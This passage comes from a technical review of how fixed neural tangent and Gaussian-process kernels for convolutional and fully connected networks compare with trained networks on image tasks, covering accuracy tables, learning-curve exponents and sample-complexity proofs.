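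More data did not make up for a less suitable kernel. With two million synthetic images, the FCN's kernel was still more than seven percentage points less accurate than the pooled CNTK with 50,000 real ones. With five million, the flattened kernel was less accurate than the pooled Myrtle kernel with 50,000 whitened images. Synthetic images probably help less than real ones, but the larger training set was 40 times the size of the smaller one in the first comparison and 100 times in the second.

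On CIFAR-5m, the squared error of all three kernels fell as a power of the number of images, over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent β was larger for the flattened CNN than for the FCN, and larger again for the pooled CNN. The theory for local targets predicts the first difference, because smaller patches raise the exponent, but not the second. In the analysis of Favero and colleagues, weight sharing with pooling lowers the error by a constant factor and leaves the exponent unchanged.

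The 2019 results show the same pattern. As the number of images n grew from 2,000 to 50,000, the classification error of the best flattened CNTK fell roughly as n^(−0.16), and that of the best pooled CNTK as n^(−0.23). At those rates, halving the error would take about 80 times as many images with flattening and about 19 times as many with pooling.

One possible explanation is that the Myrtle kernel also pools between layers, so it differs from the flattened kernel in more than its readout. Another is that real shifts are close to continuous, and a continuous symmetry lowers the dimension of the problem, which does raise the exponent. The experiments do not separate these effects.

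Adlam and colleagues also tried Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. The Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. It was more accurate at full resolution than on images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and its exponent was larger. If having more pixels in itself slowed learning, the kernel should have learned more slowly at full resolution, where each image has four times as many pixels.

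Adlam and colleagues compared the full solution on 1.6 million images with approximations that need less computation, including some that build every prediction from at most 50,000 reference images. The full solution was clearly more accurate. This agrees with the rule that n examples are enough to learn roughly n eigenfunctions, and it suggests that eigenfunctions beyond the first 50,000 still improve accuracy. The evidence is indirect, because they chose the reference images at random, and 50,000 random images do not span exactly the top 50,000 eigenfunctions.

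### Very small training sets

The kernel's built-in preferences should matter most when there is little data. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compares CNTKs with ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer CNN, on random subsets of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows some of the results, again as the percentage of test images classified correctly.

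| Training images | ResNet-34 | 5-layer CNTK | 14-layer CNTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| 80 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| 320 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| 640 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| 1,280 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 48.9 |

The deeper kernel's lead peaked at 3.4 points with 320 images and had disappeared by 1,280. The shallower kernel was already behind at 640. With 10 images, the deeper kernel's lead was less than a point, smaller than the variation of about two points between random subsets. In a separate test, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues improved accuracy on a few-shot image task by replacing the usual linear classifier with a CNTK, applied to features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

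Shankar and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 comparison and reached a different conclusion about networks. Their own kernels beat the CNTK on these small subsets. A network with the same architecture as their kernel did much worse than both kernels at first, but overtook both once they added batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within each batch of images. They suspect the first network had trained badly. The kernel's lead on small samples may therefore reflect how hard it is to train a network on a few hundred images. Kernel regression doesn't have that problem, because its solution comes from a formula.

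### Matching the symmetries of the images

Locality and pooling improve the kernels' accuracy, which is consistent with the theory but does not show that the theory's explanation is correct. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, tested that explanation more directly by removing a particular kind of structure from the images.

Their starting point is that an FCN's kernel does not change when both inputs undergo the same rotation. One fixed rotation of all 3,072 input numbers, applied to every training and test image, therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. Such a rotation does not turn the picture on its side. It mixes all the pixel values together, and the result looks like noise. For convolutional kernels, a smaller set of transformations has no effect:

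| Kernel | Transformations that leave all predictions unchanged | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | Any rotation of all 3,072 input numbers | 4,717,056 |
| CNN, flattened | A separate rotation of the three colour values at each pixel | 3,072 |
| CNN, pooled | One rotation of the three colour values, the same at every pixel | 3 |

All these transformations are reversible, so the altered images contain the same information as the originals. Xiao and Pennington applied random transformations of these kinds to CIFAR-10 and ran regression again with the NTKs of networks with eight hidden layers. On the original images, the flattened kernel reached 67% accuracy and the pooled kernel 77%. When they rotated the colours separately at each pixel, the pooled kernel's accuracy fell to 67%, the same as the flattened kernel's on the original images.

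This drop shows that the ten points from pooling come from comparing patches at different positions, which helps only if the same object looks similar wherever it appears. Separate rotations give the object different colours at each position, so these comparisons stop being useful. Rotating all 3,072 numbers together, which destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels, brought the convolutional kernels down to about the accuracy of the FCN kernel.

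Xiao and Pennington conclude that accuracy falls as the learning method becomes insensitive to more transformations that would ruin a real image. Their argument ranks the three kinds of kernel, but it does not distinguish local from global pooling, because the method is insensitive to the same transformations with either. In the experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues, local pooling was almost three points better.

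### Predicting the learning curve

A ranking is a weak test of a theory meant to predict the whole learning curve. Predicting the curve requires the kernel's eigenvalues on real images and the power of the labels in each eigenfunction. Canatar and colleagues computed these numerically for fully connected kernels on MNIST. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025), Karkada and colleagues aim to get them from simple measurements of the data.

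Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, follow the same strategy and describe its steps. They replace the kernel with a power series in the dot product,

c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + (c₂/2)(x·x′)² + …,

with coefficients that make the two kernels agree for inputs of typical length. They assume that the coefficients fall steeply with degree. The eigenfunctions are then approximately polynomials, which they find one degree at a time by making each new polynomial uncorrelated with those of lower degree.

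The kernel's eigenvalues depend on the statistics of the data. If the input coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances γ₁, γ₂, …, and we ignore the kernel's terms beyond the square, then xᵢ has eigenvalue c₁γᵢ and the product xᵢxⱼ of two different coordinates has eigenvalue c₂γᵢγⱼ. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01, the product of two coordinates of variance 10 has eigenvalue 1, while a single coordinate of variance 0.01 has eigenvalue 0.01. Kernel regression therefore learns the product from far fewer examples than the single coordinate, although the product has the higher degree.

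In photographs, the principal components play the role of these coordinates. A few smooth components hold most of the variance and fine detail holds very little, so a kernel on raw images learns functions of fine detail late. Whitening makes the variances nearly equal, so the kernel learns these functions earlier. This probably explains part of whitening's large effect on the Myrtle kernels, although Shankar and colleagues did not test the explanation.

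The method does not extend directly to convolutional kernels because its power series depends only on the dot product of whole images, which treats neighbouring and distant pixels alike. Turnbull and Simon also used rotation-invariant kernels, and their data were synthetic sequences from a regression task, not images.

One recent study, *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026), does examine the spectrum of a convolutional NTK on photographs. It concerns diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. These models train on images mixed with random noise and can end up copying their training images. Urfin and colleagues used greyscale photographs of faces, 32 × 32 pixels each, and paired each of n photographs with m noise samples, giving nm training examples. Their kernel is the NTK of a CNN without pooling.

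For kernels that depend only on the dot product, Urfin and colleagues derived a spectrum with two separate groups of eigenvalues, each of size d when n is proportional to the number of pixels d. The eigenvalues in the first group grow with n and correspond to general features of the images, while those in the second do not grow with n and correspond to noise in particular training examples. The convolutional kernel on faces also had two groups, but the first contained about n eigenvalues instead of d. They suggest that the cause is the uneven variance and low effective dimension of real images. But their experiment differs from their theory in both the data and the kernel, so convolution could also be responsible.

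They then kept only the r largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The generated faces became more realistic as r increased, and this happened at about the same r for every n. Copying of training images began at an r proportional to n, so with few photographs it started before the faces reached their best quality, and with more photographs it started only later. Once n was large enough, the test error was lowest near r = n. The experiment links specific parts of a convolutional kernel's spectrum to its behaviour on photographs, which accuracy figures cannot do. However, it varies the rank of one kernel and does not compare architectures, so it does not measure what convolution contributes.

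For convolutional kernels on photographs, the predicted ranking has agreed well with experiments. Favero and colleagues also found that the exponents for different filter sizes followed the predicted order on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but their values did not match the predictions. None of these studies predicted a convolutional kernel's learning curve on photographs from its computed eigenvalues and the power of the labels.

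### Preparation of the images and choice of settings

Differences in how studies prepare images can affect accuracy as much as architecture does. Whitening raised the accuracy of the five-layer Myrtle kernel by eight points, about as much as locality did in the experiments of Novak and colleagues. The steps between the reported accuracies, from 66% to 91%, therefore do not each measure the effect of one property of the kernel. Comparisons within one study are safest, such as the steps of Li, Wang and colleagues or the augmented results of Adlam and colleagues.

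Some of the reported gains are also slightly too high because researchers used the test images to choose settings. Li, Wang and colleagues reported test accuracy for every combination of depth and pooling window, and the best of many such figures tends to be a little too high. Shankar and colleagues adjusted one setting to maximise accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which added about 0.3 points. These effects are far too small to change the ranking. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of test images, the best Myrtle kernels scored 78.3% (Shankar and colleagues) and 79.4% (Adlam and colleagues). The FCN's kernel scored 49.1% with the same augmentation as the 79.4% kernel.

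Accuracy is also a poor measure of which eigenfunctions a kernel has learnt. The theory predicts squared error, summed over all eigenfunctions, whereas accuracy depends only on which class has the largest output. Two kernels can therefore have the same accuracy after learning different parts of the target. A direct test would compute the eigenvectors of a convolutional kernel's matrix on CIFAR-10 and measure how much of the labels' power lies along each one. Several groups have already computed such matrices, which is the step that takes the most computation. It would be harder to work out which functions of the pixels the eigenvectors represent, and whether they are the local, low-degree functions that the theorems describe.

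## Trained finite-width networks compared with their kernels

Kernel regression approximates a trained network only if the network's tangent kernel stays fixed during training. Practical CNNs have tens or hundreds of channels per layer and train in large steps, so their kernels change. To measure the effect, researchers train a network, run kernel regression with the same architecture's kernel on the same images, and compare the test errors.

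### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee and colleagues compared trained networks with their kernels for three ReLU architectures on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The FCN had three layers of 2,048 units. The two CNNs had eight layers of 512 channels with 3 × 3 filters, and either a flattened or a pooled readout. They trained the base version of each network in small steps on the squared error until it fitted the training set, which is about as close to the kernel theory as ordinary training comes. They then varied the training method, and used 5,000 further images to choose the settings, including the ridge for the kernels. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

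| Architecture | Base network | Best tuned network | Average of 64 base networks | NTK | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 46.2 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| CNN, flattened | 60.7 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| CNN, pooled | 80.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The kernels outperform the FCN even after the FCN is tuned. The pooled CNN outperforms the kernels even without tuning, and the flattened CNN does so once it is tuned.

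The fourth column shows why the FCN does worse than its kernel. Each random initialisation gives a somewhat different trained function, and this variation adds to the test error. Infinite-width regression avoids it by using the mean prediction. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks removes most of the variation. The averaged FCN matches its kernel, and the averaged CNNs perform much better than theirs.

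Linearised networks keep their initial kernel throughout training, so they help show where the CNNs' lead comes from. Their averages reached 58.0% for the FCN and 65.5% for the flattened CNN, close to the infinite-width kernels. Finite width alone therefore does not make a flattened CNN better than its kernel. The ordinary CNN's extra six points come from changes in the kernel during training.

Lee and colleagues could not run this check for the pooled CNN because its linearised version still classified less than 90% of the training images correctly after more than ten million steps. Pooling increases the kernel's condition number by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels, which slows the linearised network's training by the same factor. The ordinary pooled CNN did not have this difficulty, so its initial kernel poorly describes how it learns.

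Two common training practices push networks away from the kernel regime:

- **Large learning rates.** With a fixed kernel, a step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so training diverges if ηλ exceeds 2. An ordinary network can survive a larger step by moving to weights where the largest eigenvalue is smaller, which changes its kernel. Large steps added one or two points for the FCN and the pooled CNN. For the flattened CNN they added about five points or almost nothing, depending on how the network scaled its weights.
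- **Weight decay.** This penalty on the squared weights pulls them towards zero, whereas a ridge in NTK regression pulls them towards their starting values. On its own it added a point or two. Combined with early stopping, it raised the flattened CNN from 60.7% to 75.9%.

*Is deeper better?* (2020) found that even very wide trained networks approach the test error of the NTK only when the learning rate is small enough, and that larger rates lead to feature learning.

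Lee and colleagues also tested whether the flattened CNN uses weight sharing by shifting the test images and measuring the loss of accuracy. The wide flattened CNN lost accuracy as fast as the FCN, but a CNN with 128 channels and weight decay lost it much more slowly. This fits the exact calculation, in which weight sharing has no effect on the flattened kernel. It also fits Novak and colleagues' finding that finite CNNs beat their kernel only with a large learning rate.

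The kernels lose their lead over FCNs when the training data are augmented. With shifted and mirrored training images, the best FCN reached 69.4% and the best fully connected kernel 62.4%. The kernel result averages 50 separate regressions, each on one altered copy of the training set, so it may understate what a full regression would achieve. But the fully connected kernel that Adlam and colleagues fitted to a million augmented images scored less than two points higher.

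### Why feature learning can hurt an FCN

To study the effect of a changing kernel directly, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, controlled it with a single number. They trained

F(x) = s · (f(x) − f₀(x)),

where f₀ is the network's output at its random start and s is a fixed scale. To change F by one, f has to change by only 1/s. With a large s the weights therefore hardly move and the kernel stays fixed, which is lazy training. With a small s the weights must move far and the kernel changes, which is feature learning. The crossover lies at s of order 1/√N for a network of width N. There, the kernel's total change during training is about as large as the kernel itself.

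Each task was binary classification with 10,000 images. FCNs did better with lazy training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters and CIFAR-10. A CNN with four hidden layers did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST it did best at a scale between the two regimes. The FCN results were unexpected because *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) had reported that performance degrades in the lazy regime, and concluded that this regime does not explain the success of neural networks.

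In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism for why the trained FCN does worse than its kernel. When a one-hidden-layer ReLU network learns features, from small initial weights or with weight decay, its hidden units gather into at most about n groups, where n is the number of training examples. The trained function is then a sum of one ReLU function per group, each with a sharp kink. Lazy training instead gives a sum of n kernel functions, which is smoother because each kernel function averages over infinitely many units pointing in all directions.

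They worked out what this does to learning curves for random targets on a sphere in d dimensions. With α as the target's smoothness exponent, as in the simulations with known targets, the learning-curve exponents are

- lazy training (NTK): β = min(α, 2(d − 1) + 2)/(d − 1)
- feature learning: β = min(α, (d − 1) + 3)/(d − 1)

For rough targets, the exponent is α/(d − 1) for both lazy training and feature learning. For very smooth targets in more than two dimensions, the error falls faster with lazy training as the number of examples grows. In five dimensions, the exponents are 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for feature learning, so cutting the error to a hundredth of its value takes about 6 times as many examples with lazy training and 14 times as many with feature learning. The derivation is heuristic, but simulations with constant targets in two, three and five dimensions agreed with it,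 apart from small deviations where training had not finished.

These formulas alone cannot explain the results on images. With 784 pixels, the two exponents differ only if α exceeds 786, which requires a target with hundreds of derivatives in every direction. The argument for images instead relies on smoothness in particular directions. A small smooth deformation, such as a slight stretch of a handwritten digit, almost never changes the label, so a good classifier should be nearly constant along all such deformations. A few kinked units represent such a function poorly.

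Petrini and colleagues measured relative sensitivity, which is the average squared change in a network's output when an image is deformed, divided by the average squared change when random noise of the same size is added. Their deformations moved each pixel by about one position. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, lazy FCNs consistently had lower relative sensitivity than FCNs that had learnt features, and they also had lower test errors.

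Feature learning also helped FCNs ignore noise in the border pixels, which lazy networks treated like any other noise. Since lazy networks still did better overall, the harm from deformations probably outweighed this benefit. The evidence is correlational, because no experiment changed the sensitivity to deformations while holding everything else fixed.

This mechanism does not explain why CNNs gain from learning features. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often do not pool and are sensitive to deformations at initialisation. This is evidence against the explanation that local filters and pooling make CNNs insensitive to deformations from the start, so that sparse features do no harm. These architectures lose their sensitivity during training, so learning features makes a CNN smoother but an FCN rougher.

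### Local kernel renormalisation

Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, trace part of the difference to weight sharing. They study networks with one hidden layer and a flattened readout, and let the number of examples n and the width N grow together at a fixed ratio. They sample the weights from the Bayesian posterior given the training data and a Gaussian prior. The average prediction is still kernel regression, but the kernel depends on the labels.

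Let K(x, x′) be the FCN's NNGP kernel, and let Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) be the same kernel applied to patch i of x and patch j of x′. Up to constants, the kernels at finite width are

- FCN: Q · K(x, x′)
- LCN: (1/m) Σᵢ Qᵢ Kᵢᵢ(x, x′)
- **CNN: (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, x′)**

The training data determine the values of Q, Qᵢ and Qᵢⱼ. At infinite width, Q and every Qᵢ equal one, and Qᵢⱼ is one when i = j and zero otherwise, so the LCN and CNN kernels are again identical. At finite width, the FCN can only rescale its whole kernel, while the LCN can weight some positions more than others. The CNN can also restore the comparisons between different positions that cancel at infinite width.

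In ridgeless regression, rescaling the kernel by a factor Q does not change the average prediction, because Q cancels. It affects only the random spread around that average. A finite FCN whose kernel is only rescaled therefore cannot outperform an infinite one with a well-chosen prior. In a related calculation, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* also finds that the average kernels inside a wide network differ from their infinite-width values only by a correction of order 1/N, aligned with the labels.

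For the CNN, a first-order expansion in n/N shows which pairs of patches gain weight:

Qᵢⱼ ≈ 1[i = j] + (c/N) · ( ỹᵀKᵢⱼỹ − Tr(KᵢⱼK̄⁻¹) ), with ỹ = K̄⁻¹y.

Here K̄ is the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training set, Kᵢⱼ is the matrix for one pair of positions, and c is a positive constant. The first term in the bracket is large when images whose patches match at positions i and j tend to have similar labels. The second term is the first term's average value if the labels came from the infinite-width network's own random functions. A pair of positions therefore gains weight when it fits the actual labels better than it would fit those random labels on average.

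The four-pixel inputs show the effect. Take two training examples, x = (1,0|0,1) and the swapped input (0,1|1,0), with labels y₁ and y₂. The derivation requires an odd nonlinearity such as tanh, for which orthogonal patches have kernel value 0, and we can scale the kernel so that identical patches have value 1. K̄ is then the identity matrix, K₁₂ has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, and the bracket for Q₁₂ equals 2y₁y₂. The similarity between the two inputs is zero at infinite width and becomes 2c·y₁y₂/N at finite width. If the labels agree, the network begins to treat the two orders of the patches as alike. If they have opposite signs, it begins to separate them. (Two examples are far too few for the theory to be accurate, so only the signs matter here.)

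The correlated output weights of Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk give the same weighted sum, but the designer sets Qᵢⱼ in advance. A finite CNN learns Qᵢⱼ from the labels, so a flattened CNN can move towards the pooled kernel when that kernel suits the labels better.

Aiudi and colleagues could not measure the numbers Qᵢⱼ directly, so they tested two consequences instead. They first trained one-layer tanh networks on random inputs labelled by a linear teacher, increasing n and N together. For each pair of inputs, they compared the similarity of the hidden activations before and after training. As n and N grew, the change in similarity shrank towards zero in the FCN but not in the CNN. They trained these networks with Adam, a standard gradient method, so the prediction held outside the Bayesian setting.

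The second experiment used 500 greyscale photographs of cars and planes from CIFAR-10, with filters that did not overlap. The FCN's test loss fell steadily with width towards its infinite-width value. The CNNs' test loss was lowest at about 50 channels, then rose towards the infinite-width value as channels were added. This matches the theory qualitatively, but other kinds of feature learning could produce the same curve. The theory covers only one hidden layer and relies on a heuristic Gaussian approximation. *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning* uses a different approximation to derive predictions for deeper finite CNNs, and also describes the trained network using a Gaussian process with an adjusted kernel.

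### Learning curves and the changing kernel

A gap in accuracy at one training-set size could close with more data, whereas a difference in the exponent β makes the relative gap in error widen. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured exponents for a small pooled CNN on distinguishing dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a synthetic image dataset. They trained the network, its initial finite-width kernel and its infinite-width NTK with the same optimiser and settings.

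| Model | Exponent β | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained CNN | 0.307 | 10 times as many |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as many |
| The CNN's kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as many |

The network's exponent stayed above the NTK's with 16 channels (0.276) or 1,024 (0.279) instead of 64, and with the learning rate tripled (0.333) or cut to a tenth (0.262). Removing momentum, using the full training set at every step or training to the end also kept it higher. Geiger and colleagues report a similar gap for a CNN on MNIST, with exponents of 1/2 for feature learning and 1/3 for lazy training. Both results come from two-way classification of simple images, so the size of the gap may differ on harder tasks.

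A CNN must eventually behave like its kernel as it widens. With 4,000 training images, Vyas and colleagues saw the CNN's test error fall with width, then rise towards the NTK's. The rise was clearer on photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. Lee and colleagues saw no such rise for pooled CNNs trained on 45,000 images. These results are consistent because the kernel limit requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples, and Lee and colleagues' networks were far from that limit.

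The network's gain seems to be stored in its final kernel. Geiger and colleagues ran kernel regression with the tangent kernel of a trained network and got about the same test error as the network itself. Vyas and colleagues confirmed this on their task, even when they fitted the final kernel to fresh images. Kernel regression therefore still describes the trained CNN if it uses the kernel from the end of training, which infinite-width theory does not provide.

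No single adapted kernel reproduces the network's whole learning curve. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from networks trained on 1,000 to 1,024,000 images and fitted each one to 500 examples. Kernels from networks trained on more images performed better across the whole range. When the researchers fixed the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images and increased the number of regression examples, the learning-curve exponents were only about 0.1. The network learns faster than any of these fixed kernels because its kernel improves as the amount of data grows.

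Vyas and colleagues also tracked the kernel during training on 64,000 images. For about the first 140 steps, roughly half a pass through the data, the kernel was almost constant and the network behaved like its linearisation. After that, the error of regression with the current kernel fell at a steady rate on logarithmic axes for the remaining 32 passes. Earlier studies described a burst of change in the first few passes followed by a slow phase. Vyas and colleagues consider their data compatible with these measurements and attribute the apparent slowdown to plotting on linear axes.

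Some properties of the spectrum survive these changes. Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, as diffusion models well beyond the lazy regime. The kernel matrices still had the two separate groups of eigenvalues that theory predicts for a fixed kernel. A penalty aimed at the group with small eigenvalues suppressed the copying of training images, so fixed-kernel theory was correct about which part of the spectrum to target. They did not compare architectures, and the result may not hold for classifiers.

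### Targets that fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently

In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) prove a theorem that shows how large the disadvantage of a fixed kernel can be. They study target functions built by applying a simple function repeatedly. Their main example is a sawtooth, made by composing a triangular bump with itself. The L-fold composition has 2^(L−1) peaks, and a ReLU network with L layers of two units can represent it exactly.

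The inputs are points on a circle, so there is only one variable, and the NTK's eigenvalues fall as k^(−2) with the frequency k. Most of the sawtooth's variation is at frequency 2^(L−1), where the eigenvalue is tiny. NTK regression on noisy labels provably needs at least on the order of 4^L examples (about a million for L = 10), while the best possible estimator for networks of this kind needs a number that grows only as a power of L. For ridgeless regression without noise, counting eigenfunctions suggests only about 2^L examples, which is still exponential in L.

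The theorem does not involve convolution, and it compares the kernel with the best estimator, which need not be a trained network. Gradient descent is known to fail on the sawtooth at moderate L. For smooth targets the exponential gap disappears, and in Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiments the NTK did at least as well as a trained network.

### How well the kernels rank architectures

In every column of the CIFAR-10 table, the pooled CNN comes first, the flattened CNN second and the FCN last. The fixed kernels therefore rank the three architectures correctly but understate the differences. The pooled CNN leads the FCN by 19 points for the NTK and by 27 points for the averaged networks.

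Whitening the images narrows the gap between kernels and networks on CIFAR-10. The pooled NTK reached 83.2% accuracy with whitening, within two points of single pooled CNNs trained on whitened images. The difference in exponents suggests that this gap would grow with more data.

The kernels predict the benefit of pooling less accurately when the training set includes shifted and mirrored copies of the images. With these copies, the best trained CNNs reached 85.6% accuracy with flattening and 86.7% with pooling, a difference of about one point, while the corresponding kernels reached 73.2% and 84.8%. Kernel regression on every shifted copy would close most of the gap between the kernels, but it needs a vast kernel matrix. A finite CNN can train on a new random shift at each step, and the flattened CNN learned to tolerate shifts almost as well as if it had pooling.

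## Proofs about trained networks outside the kernel limit

In kernel theory, smaller patches raise the exponent of the learning curve on local targets, while weight sharing helps only when combined with pooling, and together they divide the number of examples needed by the number of patches, m. These results assume a fixed kernel. Several proofs avoid this assumption by analysing the training algorithm or the network's weights directly, each on a simple artificial task.

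### Why a fully connected network needs d² examples

Li and colleagues prove that an FCN needs order d² examples to learn which half of the input has the larger sum of squares. Their proof relies on a symmetry that gradient descent on an FCN shares with regression on the FCN's kernel.

Suppose the same rotation U of the d input variables is applied to every training and test input. One FCN starts with first-layer weights W and trains on the original inputs x. A second, otherwise identical FCN starts with WUᵀ and trains on the rotated inputs Ux. Since WUᵀUx = Wx, both networks have the same hidden activations and errors. Their first-layer gradients differ only by the factor Uᵀ, so after any number of steps their first-layer weights still differ only by that factor, and their predictions agree. With Gaussian starting weights, W and WUᵀ are equally likely, so gradient descent needs exactly as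 many examples for the rotated task as for the original.

This argument works for any depth, width and learning rate, and momentum and weight decay preserve the symmetry. It therefore applies to an FCN that learns features as well as to a lazy one. Kernel regression has the same symmetry, since rotations leave the FCN's kernel unchanged.

If n examples are enough for the method to learn a task, the same n must be enough for it to learn every rotated copy of that task. In Li and colleagues' task, the input has two halves, a and b, and the label shows whether |a|² exceeds |b|². Rotating the input so that a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 turns the difference |a|² − |b|² into 2u·v. Rotating v as well gives 2u·Vv, where V can be any rotation of d/2 variables and has about d²/8 free parameters. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so only the labels give information about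 V, at most one bit each. The number of clearly different label functions grows exponentially with the number of free parameters, so the method needs order d² labels.

A regression version of the result uses targets that are weighted sums of squares, Σ αᵢxᵢ². To reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of the target's power, any method with the rotation symmetry needs at least (1 − ε)d(d + 3)/2 − 1 examples, while a two-layer CNN needs at most d. For d = 1,024 and ε = 1/2, these figures are 262,911 and 1,024. The kernel theorems also give order d² for quadratic targets. On these tasks, an FCN trained by gradient descent therefore needs order d² examples even outside the kernel limit, where it can learn features.

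The proof requires Gaussian inputs. Photographs do not look the same after a rotation of their pixel vectors, so the images themselves could contain information about U. Li and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images, labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger norm. CNNs with ten channels still did better than FCNs with thousands of units per layer.

The Adam optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. FCNs trained with Adam still treat all orderings of the pixels alike, and this symmetry gives a weaker bound. In Li and colleagues' example, each image is a ring of d pixels, all dark except for two bright ones. The bright pixels are either adjacent or separated by one pixel, and the label records which. Reordering pixels that are dark in every training image leaves the training set unchanged, but it can turn a test image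 of one class into one of the other. An FCN trained with Adam is equally likely to give either image a particular label, so it often mislabels one of them. It needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its error rate to 25%, while a two-layer CNN fitted to nine examples has a 99% probability of making no errors.

An older explanation is that a CNN has fewer weights to estimate. In *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2018) used this idea to derive bounds on the number of examples needed. According to Li and colleagues, the upper bound for convolutional filters and the lower bound for linear classifiers apply to different sets of tasks, so together they do not show that an FCN fails where a CNN succeeds. Experiments also count against this explanation. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected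 Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with two, four and six layers and a range of widths, and the CNNs were more accurate whatever the number of weights.

### Tasks that separate locality from weight sharing

Li and colleagues did not include an LCN, so their result does not show which property of the CNN matters. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) and *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compare all three architectures. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also proved results for all three, but about computation rather than the number of examples. The table omits constants and most logarithms. The input has d variables, and in Lahoti and colleagues' task it consists of m patches of q variables each, so d = mq.

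| | Wang and Wu | Lahoti and colleagues | Malach and Shalev-Shwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Product of two alternating sums of squares, one from each half of the input | Sign of a hidden pattern that appears in one random patch | Function of about log d neighbouring variables at a fixed place |
| Inputs | Gaussian | Gaussian noise of variance σ² plus the pattern | Random signs (for the FCN result) |
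| FCN | At least d² | At least σ²m²q | Gradient descent stalls unless the network is larger than any power of d |
| LCN | About d | Between σ²mq and σ²m(m + q) | Learns in polynomial time |
| CNN | At most log² d | At most σ²(m + q) | Learns in polynomial time |
| Basis of the upper bounds | Best fit with a penalty on the weights | Two steps of gradient descent | Gradient descent with the first layer close to its start |

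In Wang and Wu's task, each pair of neighbouring variables contributes a term x₁² − x₂² to one of the two sums, and swapping the two variables flips the term's sign. The LCN has separate weights for every pair, and standard random initialisation favours neither order. SGD and Adam therefore learn the task equally well whichever pairs are swapped, so the LCN has to learn one sign per pair, which takes order d examples. A CNN applies the same filter to every pair, so it needs to learn the sign only once. The lower bounds of order d and d² are proportional to the variance of the label noise, so they do not rule out faster learning from noiseless labels.

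Lahoti and colleagues object that in both this task and Li and colleagues' task, the label depends on the whole input and no local pattern can appear in different places. In their own task, a fixed pattern of q numbers, multiplied by +1 or −1, appears in one of m patches chosen at random, and noise is added to every variable. The label is that sign. Each patch therefore contains the pattern in only one in m examples.

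For an FCN, the m versions of the pattern are unrelated directions in a space of mq dimensions. Learning one direction takes about σ²mq examples that contain it, so learning all of them takes about σ²m²q. An LCN's wiring fixes where each patch lies, so it only has to find a direction in q dimensions, but it has to do so m times. A CNN learns one pattern from all the examples together. For a 32 × 32 colour image cut into 64 patches of 48 numbers, the bounds are 196,608 for the FCN, between 3,072 and 7,168 for the LCN, and 112 for the CNN, all multiplied by σ². Locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 27 here. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the CNN's m + q should be q and that the extra m comes from their analysis of gradient descent. If so, weight sharing would reduce the number by the full factor of 64.

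The task of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz separates the effect of locality from that of weight sharing, because the relevant variables are always in the same positions. In one instance, the target is the product of ten neighbouring signs among 1,024. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten variables, and the random starting weights of an FCN do not favour neighbours over any other choice, so the initial gradient for this target is tiny. By their bound, its typical length is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a network with 1,000 hidden units. CNNs and LCNs both learn the task, and weight sharing gives no benefit in the proof.

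This result is more informative about locality than about feature learning. In the CNN proof, the first layer barely moves from its random start and the output weights do the learning, which is close to the kernel setting. The FCN result, as Lahoti and colleagues point out, shows only that the gradient is too small for a computer with finite precision to use, so it is not a lower bound on the number of examples needed.

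### Weight sharing and shifted copies

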